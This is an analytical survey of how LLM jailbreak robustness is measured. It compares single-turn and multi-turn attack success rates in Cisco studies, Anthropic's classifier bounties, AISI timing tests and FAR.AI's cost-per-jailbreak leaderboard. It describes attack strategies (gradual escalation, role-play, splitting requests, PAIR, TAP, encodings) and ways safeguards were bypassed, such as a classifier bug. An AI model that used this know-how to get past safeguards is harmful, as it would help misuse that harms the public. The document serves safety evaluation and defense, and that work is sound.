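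Bin Safi had no established correct answers to compare the judges with. In a small check, human raters found compliance in about 27% of replies from the first model and 28% from the second, while the reference judge found 16.5% and 14.9% on the same items. This suggests that even the reference judge missed successful attacks, though the samples were too small to say how many. The study also left out judges trained for this work, such as HarmBench's. When Bin Safi excluded the three small models, the highest compliance rate was still two to three times the lowest.

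She recommends publishing how many replies received each label. A judge that has labeled 180 replies as evasions and none as compliance needs checking, however often it agrees with another judge overall.

Refusal rates also depend on such decisions. When someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the reply could count as a refusal or as an evasion. After Bin Safi settled this question and reconciled other inconsistencies in Claude Opus 5's labels, the refusal rate for the first model fell from about 58% to 41%. The share of compliant replies hardly changed, from 21.8% to 22.0%. A static test that reported only refusals would have made the relabeling look like a large loss of safety.

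### Compliance that gives the attacker nothing

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT because a model may comply with a harmful request and still give a useless answer. Later research found the same problem in newer models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites 2025 work by Yan and colleagues, who found that many supposed jailbreaks produced invented or impractical instructions. They also found that judges respond more to malicious wording than to genuine harmful knowledge. In another 2025 study, Panfilov and colleagues described models that give deceptive answers that sound harmful enough to fool a judge.

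HarmBench can count a model's attempt to comply as a successful attack even if the output would not work in practice, and so could the human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. High success rates under this rule are evidence that the safeguard failed, but weaker evidence that an attacker got usable help.

If testers count every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, useless answers raise both the static and adaptive success rates. The adaptive rate usually rises more, because attacks that add strings of odd characters or translate a request, like the one Nguyen and colleagues tested, can also make the reply useless.

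### Prompts that are not harmful

Faulty prompts distort the results even when compliance is judged perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "political activities" prompts and found that only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy forbids.

Most of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign e-mails, without naming a candidate or an audience. Llama 3 often replied with generic templates or asked for details. It refused the one prompt that clearly called for a violation. But the study that introduced the prompts reported its highest attack success rate in this category, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented it as a failure to enforce the policy.

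Harmless prompts raise the measured attack success rate in both kinds of test, but they raise the static rate more. Suppose that 30% of the prompts in a list are harmless and the model answers all of them. If the true success rate on the other 70% is 2% in a static test and 70% under adaptive attack, the measured rates are 31.4% and 79%. The gap shrinks from 68 percentage points to 47.6, and the static test makes the model look much less safe than it is. If a model refuses the harmless prompts too, its refusal rate rises even though it is less useful and no safer.

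## Current commercial models scored under single-turn and multi-turn tests

Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, has twice scored the same set of models on single prompts and on multi-turn attacks. The later study covers closed commercial models, whose developers sell access but do not release the parameters. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. (Grok 4.1 Fast counts twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.)

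Each model received 2,006 single prompts, for a total of 30,090 across all models. Most lists of harmful requests are plainer than this one, which Cisco's researchers built from adversarial prompts that use manipulations such as impersonation or paraphrase. They deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The single-turn half of the study is therefore a static test of jailbreak prompts.

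In the multi-turn half, the attacker could adapt each message to the model's replies. It used five strategies: gradual escalation as in Crescendo, role-play, ambiguous context, splitting a request into parts, and rewording it after a refusal. The attacker made 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model.

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Difference in points |
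|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | +54.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | +55.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% | +19.5 |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | −34.1 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% | −34.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | +21.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% | +18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | +12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2–3.6% | 13.0–13.5% | about +10 |
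| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | +9.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% | −26.2 |

The single-turn figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. The remaining models, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano, had multi-turn rates of 12.2% and 12.6%, about half the rate of the full GPT-5.4.

### How the ranking changes

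Gemini 3 Pro looked far safer than Nova Micro on single prompts, but it failed more than twice as often as Nova Micro under multi-turn attack. Nova 2 Lite had one of the four highest single-turn rates and the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 matched the Claude models on single prompts, but multi-turn attacks succeeded considerably more often against GPT-5.4 than against them.

The two tests can also show different amounts of progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the single-turn rate fell by about two-fifths, more than chance would normally produce with 2,006 prompts, while the multi-turn rate stayed about the same.

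Switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn attack success rate by 44.8 percentage points but its single-turn rate by only 10.2. This is one of the study's cleaner comparisons because the model and test procedure were the same. Customers who choose the faster, non-reasoning mode may unknowingly give up a lot of protection.

Success rates varied much less by attack strategy than by model. Across all models, they ranged from 20.0% for gradual escalation to 29.9% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were 80 to 89 percentage points apart.

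Combining the two tests into one number hides these differences. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley describe a public leaderboard where Cisco weights resistance on each test equally. With the rates in the table, Gemini 3 Pro would score 54 out of 100 and Nova Micro 52, although they have opposite weaknesses. Conley and Chang propose reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points. That rule would flag Nova 2 Lite but pass Claude Opus 4.5, even though its rate rises fivefold under multi-turn attack.

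### Why the gap can reverse

All three Nova models did worse on single prompts than in conversation, and no other model did. Chance can't explain gaps of 26 to 35 points, since the margin of error for the single-turn rates is at most 2.1 points. Something in Amazon's models or service must have interacted with one of the several differences between the two tests.

One difference between the tests is their subject matter. Single prompts succeeded most often when they asked for hate speech, profanity or specialized advice. In the multi-turn test, requests about murder succeeded most often (61.3% of 75 attacks), while attacks about bomb threats succeeded only 3.7% of the time. A model that refuses violent requests more often than profane ones would look worse on the single prompts, even if multi-turn conversation didn't make it any easier to attack.

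The quality of the attacks may differ too. Many of the single prompts had worked before, whereas the multi-turn attacker had to improvise its messages. If the single prompts happened to suit Nova's weaknesses, the study compared a proven attack with an improvised one. Conley and Chang do not report which models the prompts had worked on.

Counting is another possible cause. The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, and a conversation contains 4.8 attacks on average, but the study does not explain how it divides a conversation into attacks. Suppose that a conversation counted as a success if any attack in it worked. Nova 2 Lite's rate would then be about 8% if the successes came from a few conversations, and up to 38% if each came from a different one. The single-turn rate was 34%, so the reversal might disappear. (Grouping the single prompts by behavior would raise that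 rate as well.)

Judging errors are a less likely explanation. Conley and Chang took the success labels from an existing Cisco dataset and did not recheck them. But the judge recorded a success rate of only 2.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same single prompts, so it can't have been marking failed attacks as successes at random. It would have to have mislabeled Nova's replies in particular.

Cloud providers' filters may also have affected the results. Cisco meant to test models without filters, but Sambamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that some providers apply filters that customers can't switch off. A filter that reads a whole conversation might stop more multi-turn attacks than single-prompt attacks. Sambamoorthy and colleagues don't name the providers, so there is no direct evidence that this happened with Nova.

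Finally, the reversal may be real. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) compared the same attacks in both formats and found similar averages, 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations, but individual models showed opposite patterns. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single prompts. On GPT-3.5, a third of the attacks worked only as single prompts, and none worked only as conversations. Some models therefore resist conversations better than single prompts. To find out whether Nova is one of them, Cisco would have to run the same behaviors in both formats with the same judge.

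### The 2025 study of open models

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar design on eight open models. The researchers drew 1,024 single prompts per model at random from a private Cisco database. For the multi-turn test, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pursue 96 harmful goals with the same five strategies, in conversations that averaged five to ten turns.

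| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 1.7 |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.1% in single-turn tests to 64.2% in multi-turn tests. Chang and colleagues describe multi-turn attacks as two to ten times as successful, but the ratios in their results range from 1.7 to 8.5.

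The ranking changed here as well. Gemma 3 1B was only fifth best on single prompts but best in conversation, which Chang and colleagues attribute to Google's emphasis on safety. Another possible explanation is that Gemma, by far the smallest model in the test with a billion parameters, often lost track of long conversations or wrote answers too poor to count as successful attacks. The good results of GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano in the 2026 study would fit this explanation, though Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model, did no better than the larger Claude models.

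The multi-turn figures from 2025 are less reliable than their two decimal places suggest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model, both wrote the attacks and judged the results, and Chang and colleagues don't report having people check its judgments. They also give the sample as 499 conversations across all models, or about a dozen for each combination of model and strategy. Yet one combination has a success rate of 94.78%, which is only possible with at least 115 cases. Either the 499 is wrong or the rates are based on something other than conversations.

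### Turns, tries and margins of error

Neither study separates the effect of conversation from that of extra tries. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about ten tries per goal would match the multi-turn rate of GPT-5.4, seven would match Gemini 3 Pro's, and five would roughly match those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok without reasoning. Some requests are harder than others, so repetition would take more tries than this. Still, these numbers are close to the five to ten turns of a typical conversation in the 2025 study, so repetition could account for much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates. It can't account for the Nova results, where one try did better than a conversation.

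Only the large differences in the 2026 study are well beyond the margin of error. If the 466 attacks per model were independent, the margin for a multi-turn rate would be up to 4.5 points. Attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the true margin wider. Nova 2 Lite's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 (7.9% against 11.2%) could therefore be due to chance, and so could most of the order among the eight models with rates below 17%.

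Cisco also has a commercial interest in the results. It links them to its own product, AI Defense, and concludes that protection has to move outside the model, where such products work. High failure rates on either test support that conclusion. The prompt database is private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The 2026 study also does not name the attacker model or state a limit on turns. But Conley and Chang published a reversal that complicates their main message, and they warn that their prompts do not represent what real users send.

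Both studies tested models without the system prompts and filters that a finished product may have. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Cisco researchers later tested finished products and got past the biological weapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation described in Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*. The Digital Trends article gives no success rates.

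### Newer models

The two Cisco studies can't show a trend because they cover different models and prompts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not compare published multi-turn rates because studies use different test behaviors, turn limits, judges and stopping rules. Showing a trend would require repeated tests of successive models under fixed conditions.

Most tests of newer models compare something other than single-turn and multi-turn attacks. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026), from F5, another security vendor, has one score for common attacks and one for agents doing multi-step work, so the tasks differ as well as the number of turns. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker reports how often prompt injections succeed within 15 attacks, with rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for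 an open model from Nvidia. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, counts universal jailbreaks (single attacks that work on most harmful requests in a domain). It reports none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The closest independent test, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), compares static with adaptive attacks on three recent Claude models. It uses 7,826 harmful requests and four kinds of attack. The simplest applies six fixed transformations, such as encodings and role-play frames. In the second, an attacker model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive, without seeing a reply. PAIR revises a prompt after each refusal, and TAP explores a tree of prompts and drops the weak branches. None of the four builds up a conversation as Crescendo does.

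| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | — |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial run) | — |
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

On Opus 4.8, TAP's success rate is 50 times that of the fixed transformations, partly because the two rates are counted differently. The fixed transformations' 0.17% is a share of attempts, with six attempts per request. It represents 80 successes, so at most 1.0% of the requests had one, and TAP's rate is about eight times that. TAP also gets several tries per request, although Franco reports that most successes came within the first one or two revisions.

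These rates are lower than the 11% to 16% that Conley and Chang measured for earlier Claude models under multi-turn attack, but they aren't evidence of progress, because Franco counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. One of the five accepted just 20% of the candidate successes, so in most cases the other four all had to agree.

On Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, the gap between one rewrite and a full search is about one point, because the single rewrite works much better than on the other two models while the search works about as well as on Opus 4.8. A narrower gap can therefore mean that a model has become easier to attack. However, Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, so some of the single rewrite's greater success may reflect a more persuasive attacker.

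## Layered safeguards and the cost of breaking them

Cisco tested models without their filters where it could, and Nasr and colleagues tested most defenses one at a time. But the companies that sell the most capable models combine several safeguards, at least for requests about weapons and cyberattacks. An attacker has to get past every safeguard with the same request and may lose their account in the attempt.

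### How the layers fit together

Refusal training is the first layer. An input classifier screens the user's message, and an output classifier screens the reply, often while the model is still writing it. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* also recommends monitors that read the model's hidden reasoning or its internal states. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes safeguards that work outside the conversation, by detecting and banning malicious users or looking for attacks that are spreading online.

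In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) measured what each layer contributed. They used a sample of queries that people had written to attack a protected version of Claude. The queries succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% of the time on one with refusal training. An input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

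Layers of safeguards tend to miss some of the same attacks, so together they miss more than they would if they failed independently. Three independent layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks. Suspicion ratings were more similar between two separate classifier models than between a classifier model and a probe of the protected model's internal states. Combining the probe with a classifier model stopped more attacks than combining the two classifier models, and it took less compute.

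### Why effort is the better measure

When a safeguard stops nearly every attempt, the measured success rate depends heavily on which attempts the testers include, so the 0.5% is not the rate an attacker should expect. Even the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the queries behind that figure, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. The researchers built another test set from prompts that did work on a model without safety training. On that set, later classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to less than 5%.

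Bans also change what a low success rate means. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and accounts are never banned, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. With the same success rate but a 5% chance of a ban on each attempt, the attacker has a 2% chance of success per account and needs about 50 accounts on average. Anthropic's tests left out bans, since participants could keep trying after the classifiers blocked them.

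Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without training who wants to build a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell whether an answer is right. A single lucky answer is of little use to such a person, so the researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks. They imagine an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker doesn't try again or find the missing answers elsewhere.

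Anthropic, AISI and FAR.AI report how much work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Each sets its own standard for what counts as one, so their figures are not directly comparable.

### The 2025 bounty

The "constitution" in Constitutional Classifiers is a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example requests and replies based on the list. The researchers vary these by translating, paraphrasing and disguising them, then train the classifiers on the results. After each token of a reply, the output classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful and stops the reply if that likelihood is too high.

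To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 per report. About 183 actively participated. The test used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. For most of the program, participants could submit a second time after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

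The paper's figure of "over 3,000" hours is the low end of an estimate centered on 4,720 hours. That estimate drew on usage logs and on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high. In that time, none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. Only four reports answered the hardest question, while more than 30 answered the easiest.

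Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than their scores suggest. Some participants exploited the grading, for example with very long replies that covered many points on the grader's list. However, one report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered, and they did not count it. Excluding it is fair in a test of the classifier, but a real attacker could have used the error.

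A bigger limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Anthropic then built more practical versions, but tested them only with fixed prompts.

| Version | Effect on ordinary traffic | Test of its strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Refused about 44% | Bounty with 405 invited participants |
| Improved version | Refused about 1.74% | Stored queries from the bounty |
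| Improved version for chemical weapons only | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Generated jailbreak prompts, including 5,681 of kinds left out of training |

The last version raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It blocked 95% of the jailbreak prompts left out of training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The paper's abstract mentions both the thousands of hours of red teaming and the 0.38% refusal figure, but they come from different versions, and the version with the low refusal figure had passed only a static test.

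### Later breaks and a new design

Further testing did find universal jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues report on a version of the same design that refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Four of the 13 got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. The prototype may have been stronger because it refused so much, or the later testers may have had more opportunity. Either way, the result of the first bounty did not hold for a version that people could use.

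Anthropic then changed the design in three steps. First, it replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the request and the reply together. This worked better but used more compute. Second, it had a small classifier screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Third, it replaced the small classifier with a probe, which sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The decision on that traffic combines both scores.

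| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost of safeguards (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

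The new design uses far less computation than the older one. Its improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's comparison of 0.05% with the 2025 figure of 0.38% suggests, because the older design's figure was only 0.073% in the new tests.

The evidence that the final system is stronger is thin. People spent about 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 such vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. They would have produced 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a 32% chance of none. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's payments partway through.

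The zero in the table for the two-classifier system covers only the bounty. Expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The reported hours aren't directly comparable, because the 27 hours for the older design count only the time of people who succeeded, while the 1,736 hours for the final system count everyone's time. If universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per hour of work, finding none in 1,736 hours shows with 95% confidence that each one takes more than about 580 hours of combined work on average. A talented person could still find one much sooner.

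Getting past the classifiers may also make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions in the form that two attacks on the older design required. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that other attacks might reduce accuracy less. *AI Security Leaderboard* cites 2026 research that found this loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it as a safeguard.

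### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI measures how long its own experts take to break a model's safeguards. In tests of two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025, they found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse each time. The first took 10 minutes, and the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

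The 10 minutes therefore don't include the work of discovering the weakness. If the inventor of the seven-hour attack published it, the next person would also need only minutes, until the developer fixed the problem. But AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

AISI does not name the two models or indicate that they came from the same developer. The comparison shows how much better protected one system was than the other, but two tests can't establish how fast protection is improving in general. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It also reported that jailbreaks for other kinds of misuse were often much easier to find than those for biology, even on the same model, and that testers needed no jailbreak for some harmful requests.

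More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI tested safeguards against weapons and cyber misuse in June and July 2026 and expressed the results in dollars. It collected 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 assembled by an experienced tester.

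The test requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber) with 72 requests in each. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least half of them.
2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests in the same domain, again with a pass mark of half.
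3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three-quarters of them in at least one domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

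The cost was lower still for some kinds of misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks at $24. FAR.AI describes the spread between models as more than a hundredfold, which is true for Grok, with a ratio of about 245, but not for Gemini, with a ratio of about 51.

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model.

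A newer version of a model was not always safer. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other domain they produced a similar or larger number on Grok 4.5.

### What the $14,200 does and doesn't show

The figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the cost of searching at random. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations would. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work. Finding one at random would be expensive, but an attacker doesn't have to search at random. An expert's 500 combinations also failed, which is some evidence against easy shortcuts, although one person designed them all and had to spread them evenly over 23 basic strategies.

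A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out every attack that learns from the target's replies. Even the follow-up messages were fixed in advance. The leaderboard is therefore a large static test, and its zeros are open to the same doubts as any other result from fixed prompts. FAR.AI notes that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective on the strongest models, where fixed ones stop making progress, but running them on so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Franco's adaptive attack on Claude Fable 5 succeeded on about 5% of a different set of harmful requests. This shows that the model's refusals can be bypassed, though the attack is not a universal jailbreak.

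The scoring was also strict. When FAR.AI compared its automated judges with human ratings of 600 replies, the judges wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those rates applied equally to all attacks, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. Clear successes are probably easier to recognize, so the true requirement is likely lower. Still, some combinations that worked on most requests may have measured below 75%. The judges missed the most in biology, about a third of successes. FAR.AI argues that these errors don't change the comparison between models, and they are too small to explain the gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

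The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Anyone without it would first have to collect and program the techniques. A skilled person, however, might spend much less than a random search would. AISI's seven-hour jailbreak of an earlier model would have cost less than $14,200 unless the expert charged over $2,000 an hour. FAR.AI presents its prices as a relative measure of difficulty, and they are more convincing as that than as estimates of what an attacker would spend.

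### Whether raising the cost is enough

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has published a proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that gets the model to ignore them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931, which showed that a system with a finite number of rules has limits on what it can prove. Vassilev argues that guardrails have a similar limit.

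The result presumably applies only to systems that still do something useful, since a system that refuses everything would be an exception. It rules out perfect security for those useful systems, but it does not show how an attacker could find the prompt or whether the search would fit within a given budget. Similarly, an attacker can in principle guess any password, but the search may take too long to be practical.

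Vassilev recommends constant testing, quick updates and preparations to limit the damage from a successful attack, so that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His proof therefore supports making attacks harder, even though it appears to show that defense is hopeless. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about defenses against misuse, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

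The approach depends on how long each jailbreak lasts and how many people can share it. If a jailbreak costs C to find and works for T days before the developer blocks it, an attacker who wants constant access must spend about C/T a day. A jailbreak that costs $14,200 and lasts ten days works out to $1,420 a day. If the developer blocks it within a day, the figure rises to $14,200 a day, even though the jailbreak is no harder to find. If 100 people share the jailbreak and split the cost, each pays a hundredth as much. Either daily price would put off a casual user paying alone, but a well-funded group could afford both. Researchers who assume an attacker with ample resources would call such a system insecure, which is reasonable for that kind of attacker.

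### How sophisticated real attempts are

If nearly all attackers are amateurs, even a modest increase in the effort an attack takes could prevent most misuse. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked for evidence in 2.2 million real conversations. Some came from ordinary chat users, and others from places where people try to break models, such as two events at the DEF CON hacker conference.

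The researchers analyzed about 104,000 conversations using 12 measures of complexity, including vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than normal conversations. Across all comparisons, the average difference was equivalent to one group scoring higher than the other 50.8% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Users' messages also did not become more complex over time. The models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to updates. They conclude that the supposed arms race between attackers and defenders has a practical limit, because ordinary users don't invent increasingly elaborate attacks.

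This conclusion is doubtful because of how they identified jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as an attempt when a program rated the user's messages as toxic, and as a success when the model's reply was toxic too. An angry user who insults the model would count as an attacker. But someone who politely leads it toward instructions for a weapon, the kind of user layered safeguards are meant to stop, would probably count as normal.

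Simple language also doesn't mean an attack is weak, since Crescendo relies on ordinary questions. The study suggests that most people who send toxic messages make no special effort, but it can't show how many users are capable of a serious attack. The typical user matters most for insults or crude jokes, but for biological weapons, one capable person among millions may matter more than all the others, and an amateur can copy what that person publishes.

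### The weakest model

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can try Grok 4.5. If several models have the necessary knowledge, the price of misuse is the price of breaking the cheapest one:

cost of misuse = lowest cost of a jailbreak among the models that are capable enough

By FAR.AI's figures, that price is $58, and it would not change if Anthropic made its own model ten times harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also concludes that overall security depends heavily on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. Switching models does carry some risk for the attacker, since each failed attempt gives a company another chance to notice them. The argument also holds only if the weaker model's answers are correct and useful, which FAR.AI did not test.

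Models that anyone can download are harder to safeguard. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove refusal training from these models and switch off any classifiers. The developer can't ban users or fix a weakness in copies that people already have. AISI mentions early evidence that leaving dangerous material out of the training data can help, but it is unclear how well this works in practice.

For this reason, AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse. It sees their main benefit as delay. Strong protection on the most capable models creates an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about a dangerous capability but most attackers can't yet use it, so governments and companies have time to prepare. AISI estimated in its report that downloadable models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, a rough guide to how long the buffer could last. The buffer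 will be shorter if one of the leading closed models is easy to jailbreak, as two of the four that FAR.AI compared were in July 2026.

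## What a robustness claim has to state

A figure such as "0% attack success" or "over $14,200 per jailbreak" depends on the test as well as the model, so readers can't interpret it without knowing what the testers tried and how they counted. Chouldechova and colleagues provide a framework for deciding what a report should contain, borrowed from the social sciences, where researchers measure things they can't observe directly, such as how democratic a country is.

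### What a success rate estimates

Suppose that 65% of patients in a drug trial survive for three years on a new treatment, compared with 40% on the old one. These numbers describe the patients in the trial. To conclude that the new treatment is better, we also have to assume that those patients resemble future patients and that three-year survival is the right outcome to compare. An attack success rate (ASR) needs similar assumptions, because people measure it on one set of attacks but use it to estimate the probability that a broader class of attacks succeeds.

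A threat model defines that probability. In this framework it has three parts:

- The success criterion determines which replies count as undesirable. It stands for the verdict of an ideal expert, which the judge in an actual test only approximates.
- The distribution of goals covers the harmful requests that matter and how much weight each one gets. The behaviors in a test set are a sample from it.
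- The conditions are the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether he or she can prepare the attack on the target itself.

Testers also need a rule for combining several attempts at a behavior into one result. Once they have made these choices, they can state exactly which probability their success rate estimates.

Two success rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they are meant to measure, and if they measure those probabilities accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first requirement conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity.

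The published comparison of 0.89 for the attack that varies decoding settings with 0.31 for GCG fails the first requirement. Both figures come from the same model and the same judge, but they estimate different probabilities:

0.89 ≈ P(at least one of 49 × 8 = 392 replies succeeds)

0.31 ≈ P(the single reply to GCG's final prompt succeeds)

Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Neither testing more behaviors nor using a perfect judge would fix the problem. GCG produced a candidate at each of its 500 steps, so a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any worked.

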